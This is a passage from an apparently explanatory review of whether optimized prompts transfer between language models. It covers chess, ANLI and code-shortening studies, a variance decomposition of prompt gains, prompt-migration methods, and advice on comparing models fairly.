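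Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested many more pairs of models. They gave eight models 559 chess puzzles, starting with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. They then ran six optimizers and tried the best prompt for each of seven models on the other seven. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did best with the starting prompt, so they only used it to test prompts from the other models. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

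These counts include very small changes. The prompt made for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, but in one case by only 0.18 points, or the equivalent of one puzzle. Without Jev's prompt, the count is 24 to 16. The prompt made for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite brought the largest gain on its own model but harmed five of the other seven.

A prompt optimized on a weak model can still help a stronger one. Jev solved only 7% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, but its optimized prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best optimizer run directly on DeepSeek averaged 16.3%. However, Lesort and colleagues chose each source model's prompt by its test score and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt that suited those particular puzzles could score well on several models, so new puzzles would give a more reliable estimate of transfer.

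In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found no general benefit from moving an optimized prompt to another model. They optimized a system prompt for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then gave each prompt to the other ten models. The models had to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 400 items from the ANLI dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, and 90.4% of answers were the same as with the recipient's starting prompt. Only about 38 answers changed per pair of models, so chance alone could move a pair's accuracy by about a point, and the average is more informative than any single pair's result.

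The starting prompts may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. The chess instruction was a bare sentence, so almost any sensible advice could improve on it. The ANLI prompt already listed the three permitted answers, and the optimizer ran for only 20 steps. If the new prompts barely helped the models they were made for, there was little improvement to carry over to other models. How well prompts appear to transfer therefore depends partly on how weak the starting prompt was.

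Good example orders also transfer poorly between models. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found that orders that worked well for one size of GPT model didn't reliably work well for another. The models tested are old, but the result is a useful warning that the best prompt can differ even between models from the same family.

### Shortened and unreadable prompts

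Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, studied how a prompt shortened for one model transfers to others. Their prompt contained a long worked example of turning requests for Python code into logical expressions. A program deleted parts of the example and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the same output on two test inputs. On average, this removed 65% of the characters. They then gave each of six open models the examples shortened for the other five.

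At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 transfers produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78% relative to the output with the full prompt. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to 57%. When the researchers repeated both the shortening and the transfer at a temperature of 0.5, 28 transfers produced usable output, and the average including failures was 70%. They used only two test inputs, the same ones that guided the deletions, so these figures don't show how well the shortened examples would work on other requests.

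How well a shortened example transferred depended heavily on the source model, the one it was shortened for. At temperature zero, the example shortened for Gemma 2 9B kept about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7% on the other models, while the one for Qwen2.5 32B kept about 63 tokens and worked on none of them. At the higher temperature, Qwen's example kept about 97 tokens and averaged 93.4%. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that aggressive shortening removes content that other models need, which is plausible because the procedure tests the example only on the source model. Length alone isn't a reliable guide, though. Llama 3.3 70B's example was the shortest, at about 29 tokens, yet it produced usable output on four of the five other models.

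Some prompts transfer even though people can't read them. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary request, collected 100 replies *d*ᵢ from the small model Vicuna 7B, and searched for another prompt *p* that made those replies as likely as possible:

*p* = argmax Σ log P(*d*ᵢ | *p*)

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The researchers made 100 such prompts and had GPT-4 rate how well other models' replies answered the original requests, on a scale of 1 to 3. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna itself.

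The optimized strings may transfer because a capable model could guess the request from the words they contain. They often keep the most important words, such as "aerate soil", and the search began from a readable prompt that GPT-4 had suggested. To test this explanation, the strings could be compared with prompts that combine the same keywords with random filler. If those prompts worked equally well, the optimized filler would contribute little to the transfer.

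### Why gains get lost

A prompt's score on a particular model can be split into four parts:

score = typical score + general quality of the prompt + fit between prompt and model + luck

Choosing the highest score on the source favours prompts that do well on the last three parts, but only general quality carries over to a new model. If these parts vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that carries over is

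σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(fit) + σ²(luck))

Suppose that across prompts, quality and fit each have a standard deviation of three points and luck has a standard deviation of two. Quality's share of the variance is then 9/22, or 41%, so a prompt that leads by eight points on the source would lead by about 3.3 on the recipient. If the tester instead reran the prompt on the source with new items, quality and fit would both remain, so the expected lead would be 6.5 points. A lead that shrinks in this second test was partly luck, while one that persists on the source but disappears on the recipient came from fit.

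Luck clearly affects some results. In the chess study, the optimizers changed the starting prompt in 43 combinations of model and method. In 16 of these, the new prompts had a lower average test score than the starting prompt on the model they were made for. Choosing prompts that were lucky in training would produce such losses, although one of the six methods adds solved examples without checking whether they help. Luck explains much less of the loss in Shi and colleagues' results, because their prompts raised DeepSeek V3's score by 16.7 points on test items the optimizer hadn't seen. They reported the best test result among the leading prompts, which may inflate this figure slightly. Most of the drop on GPT-4.1 must therefore come from the prompts' fit to DeepSeek V3.

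Chlenski and colleagues measured differences in fit more directly. They gave all their models the same ten alternative system prompts and recorded how each prompt shifted the log-odds of the answers. On average, the shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variance in another's shifts, while the log-odds themselves shared 48% of their variance. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the figures were about 10% and 84%. So a new prompt can affect two closely related models quite differently, even when they mostly agree on the answers.

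An optimized prompt probably fits its original model partly because the optimizer corrects that model's mistakes, and another model makes different ones. Chlenski and colleagues interpret their transfer results this way. The strongest support comes from Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), who moved prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*. On a test of biomedical sentence similarity, GPT-3.5 scored 25% with a plain prompt, and optimization raised that by 37 to 45 points, depending on the method. GPT-4o scored 70% with the same plain prompt, and the prompt optimized for GPT-3.5 added only 2.3 points. GPT-4o presumably didn't make many of the mistakes the prompt was designed to prevent.

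Models may also prefer different formats because their developers trained them on differently formatted text. Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *APO-DD*. Their task was to sort the messages of a busy group chat into separate conversations. They optimized either the instructions or the layout of the chat in the prompt for Qwen3.5 9B, using four versions of the task. The new layouts raised Qwen's score in all four versions, but most of them lowered Gemma 4 12B's score. In contrast, the new instructions raised Gemma's score in three versions, and in the fourth the optimizer had found nothing better than the original.

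This suggests that layouts are more specific to a model than instructions are. But the study covers one pair of models, with one optimization run per setting, and some of the layouts also contained brief instructions. It also didn't compare the layouts with the models' training data, so the link to training formats is still a conjecture.

The chess results suggest something similar. All the methods that worked best on Flash Lite added solved examples, but adding examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 8.5 points, even though the examples came from Luna's own correct answers. Differences in how models use examples could explain why Flash Lite's prompt transferred poorly.

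Label bias is another possible cause. An order of examples may work well because it offsets one model's bias towards Positive, in which case it would make things worse for a model already biased towards Negative. Guo and Yuan found that the same arrangement of examples could push different models towards different labels. But the transfer studies didn't measure label bias, so they can't show how much of the loss it causes. Researchers could test this by calibrating both models and checking whether their rankings of the prompts become more alike. Label bias is an unlikely explanation for chess, where the possible answers change with every position.

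Model size doesn't predict which way prompts will transfer. Lesort and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which prompts made for small models worked on larger ones but not the reverse. Melamed and colleagues found the opposite for their unreadable prompts in the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size. The shortened examples made for a 9-billion-parameter model transferred better than those made for a 72-billion-parameter model.

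### Methods for migrating a prompt

Davari and colleagues found that re-optimizing an old prompt on a new model can make the prompt worse. They compared several ways of getting a prompt for GPT-4o, running each five times. The old prompt had been optimized for GPT-3.5, and the ordinary optimizer was PromptAgent, which revises a prompt in response to errors.

| Task | Plain, unchanged | Old, unchanged | Plain, re-optimized | Old, re-optimized | Old, with TRAS |
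|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 71.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 54.8% | 58.2% | 79.0% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Questions about penguins | 92.9% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Biomedical similarity | 69.9% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 88.3% |
| CB | 79.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 87.5% |

With both prompts unchanged, the old one scored slightly higher than the plain one on all five tasks. After ordinary optimization, the plain prompt scored higher on four of the five, significantly so on two. Re-optimizing the old prompt lowered its score on three tasks. Davari and colleagues attribute this to instruction loss, in which the optimizer responds to a few errors by deleting instructions that other items depend on.

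Their own method, TRAS, tries to prevent this by learning from successes as well as errors. At each step, it runs the prompt on a batch of items and separates the right answers from the wrong ones. It then asks a language model what to change, based on the errors, and separately asks which parts of the prompt to keep, based on the successes. TRAS makes each request twice and merges the replies to reduce the effect of a single odd suggestion, then rewrites the prompt. It scored highest on all five tasks.

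The experiment shows that TRAS is a better optimizer than PromptAgent when both start from the old prompt. It doesn't show that the old prompt was worth keeping, because Davari and colleagues didn't run TRAS on GPT-4o from the plain prompt. With PromptAgent, the plain prompt was usually the better starting point, and the same might be true of TRAS.

PromptBridge, a method from 2025, instead tries to learn how prompts should change between two particular models. It finds good prompts for both models on a set of practice tasks, then uses those pairs to rewrite the source model's prompt for a new task. A company with hundreds of prompts would then not need to run a separate search for each one. But Shi and colleagues' prompts transferred unevenly to GPT-4.1, which suggests that how well a prompt suits a model also depends on the task. A rule learned from other tasks could therefore miss some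 of the changes needed for a particular prompt.

### What to do when the model changes

The following procedure costs little compared with a full search:

1. Set aside two groups of labelled items, one for choosing a prompt and one for the final check.
2. Run the old prompt, a plain prompt and five to ten variants on the new model, all with the first group of items. The variants should include versions with a different layout and without the solved examples.
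3. Read some of the replies, and fix any problems with the output format before comparing scores.
4. If none of the prompts is good enough, optimize from both the plain prompt and the old one, and keep the unchanged versions as candidates.
5. Run the winner and the old prompt on the second group of items.

Comparing the old prompt with the plain one shows whether the extra instructions still help. If the two score about the same, the plain one is usually the better choice because it is cheaper to run and easier to maintain. When formatting seems to be the problem, FormatSpread can search for a better format. A list of wordings that worked poorly on the old model is less useful, since Cao and colleagues found that different models rarely do poorly on the same wordings.

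The tester should compare prompts item by item. Suppose that, out of 500 items, the model answers 40 correctly only with the old prompt and 25 correctly only with the plain prompt. The old prompt leads by 15 items, or three percentage points. The standard error is about √(40 + 25)/500, or 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about six points, which isn't enough evidence to prefer the old, longer prompt.

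The items should also resemble the prompt's real use. Lesort and colleagues had three of their models play a chess engine from ten starting positions, using prompts that had improved the models' puzzle scores. The average quality of the models' moves didn't improve significantly.

A product that switches between models needs a prompt that works on all of them. In the invented table at the start, P2 and P3 both average 72 across the two models, while P1 averages 71. P3 is the safest choice because its lower score is 71, compared with 70 for P2 and 62 for P1. Someone who had optimized only for model A would have picked P1.

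### The same prompt for every model, or each model's best

Because a prompt can fit one model better than another, the results of comparing models on the same prompt depend on where that prompt came from. Shi and colleagues' averages for the five reasoning tasks show how much the prompt's origin matters.

| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same starting prompt | 77.5% | 74.3% | 3.1 points |
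| The same prompt, optimized for DeepSeek V3 | 94.1% | 80.2% | 13.9 points |
| Each model's own optimized prompt | 94.1% | 93.8% | 0.3 points |

Comparing the models using the middle row would be misleading, even though both received identical text. The same problem can arise without an optimizer if a team develops a benchmark's prompt while testing it on one model and then uses it to evaluate others.

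Optimizing the prompt for each model can also change how the models rank. With the starting prompt, Flash Lite solved 26.3% of the chess puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna 31.7% and Muse Spark 31.9%. With the best prompt for each model, Flash Lite solved 33.9%, Muse Spark 32.7% and Luna still 31.7%. Flash Lite's lead over Muse Spark is small compared with the variation between runs. But with the starting prompt, Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much as either of the other models, so even matching their accuracy would matter to a buyer.

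Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is from the same family as Flash Lite, wrote many of the prompts in that study. Two methods that didn't use Gemini 3.5 Flash to write prompts also raised Flash Lite's accuracy by six to seven points, so the shared family probably isn't the main reason for Flash Lite's gain.

Whether to compare models on their best prompts or on their averages over a shared set of prompts depends on the purpose of the test, as Mizrahi and colleagues argue for summary scores. Comparing best prompts is fair only if every model gets the same optimizer and search budget and is then tested on new items. Tuning any of the shared prompts on one of the models makes a comparison of averages unfair.
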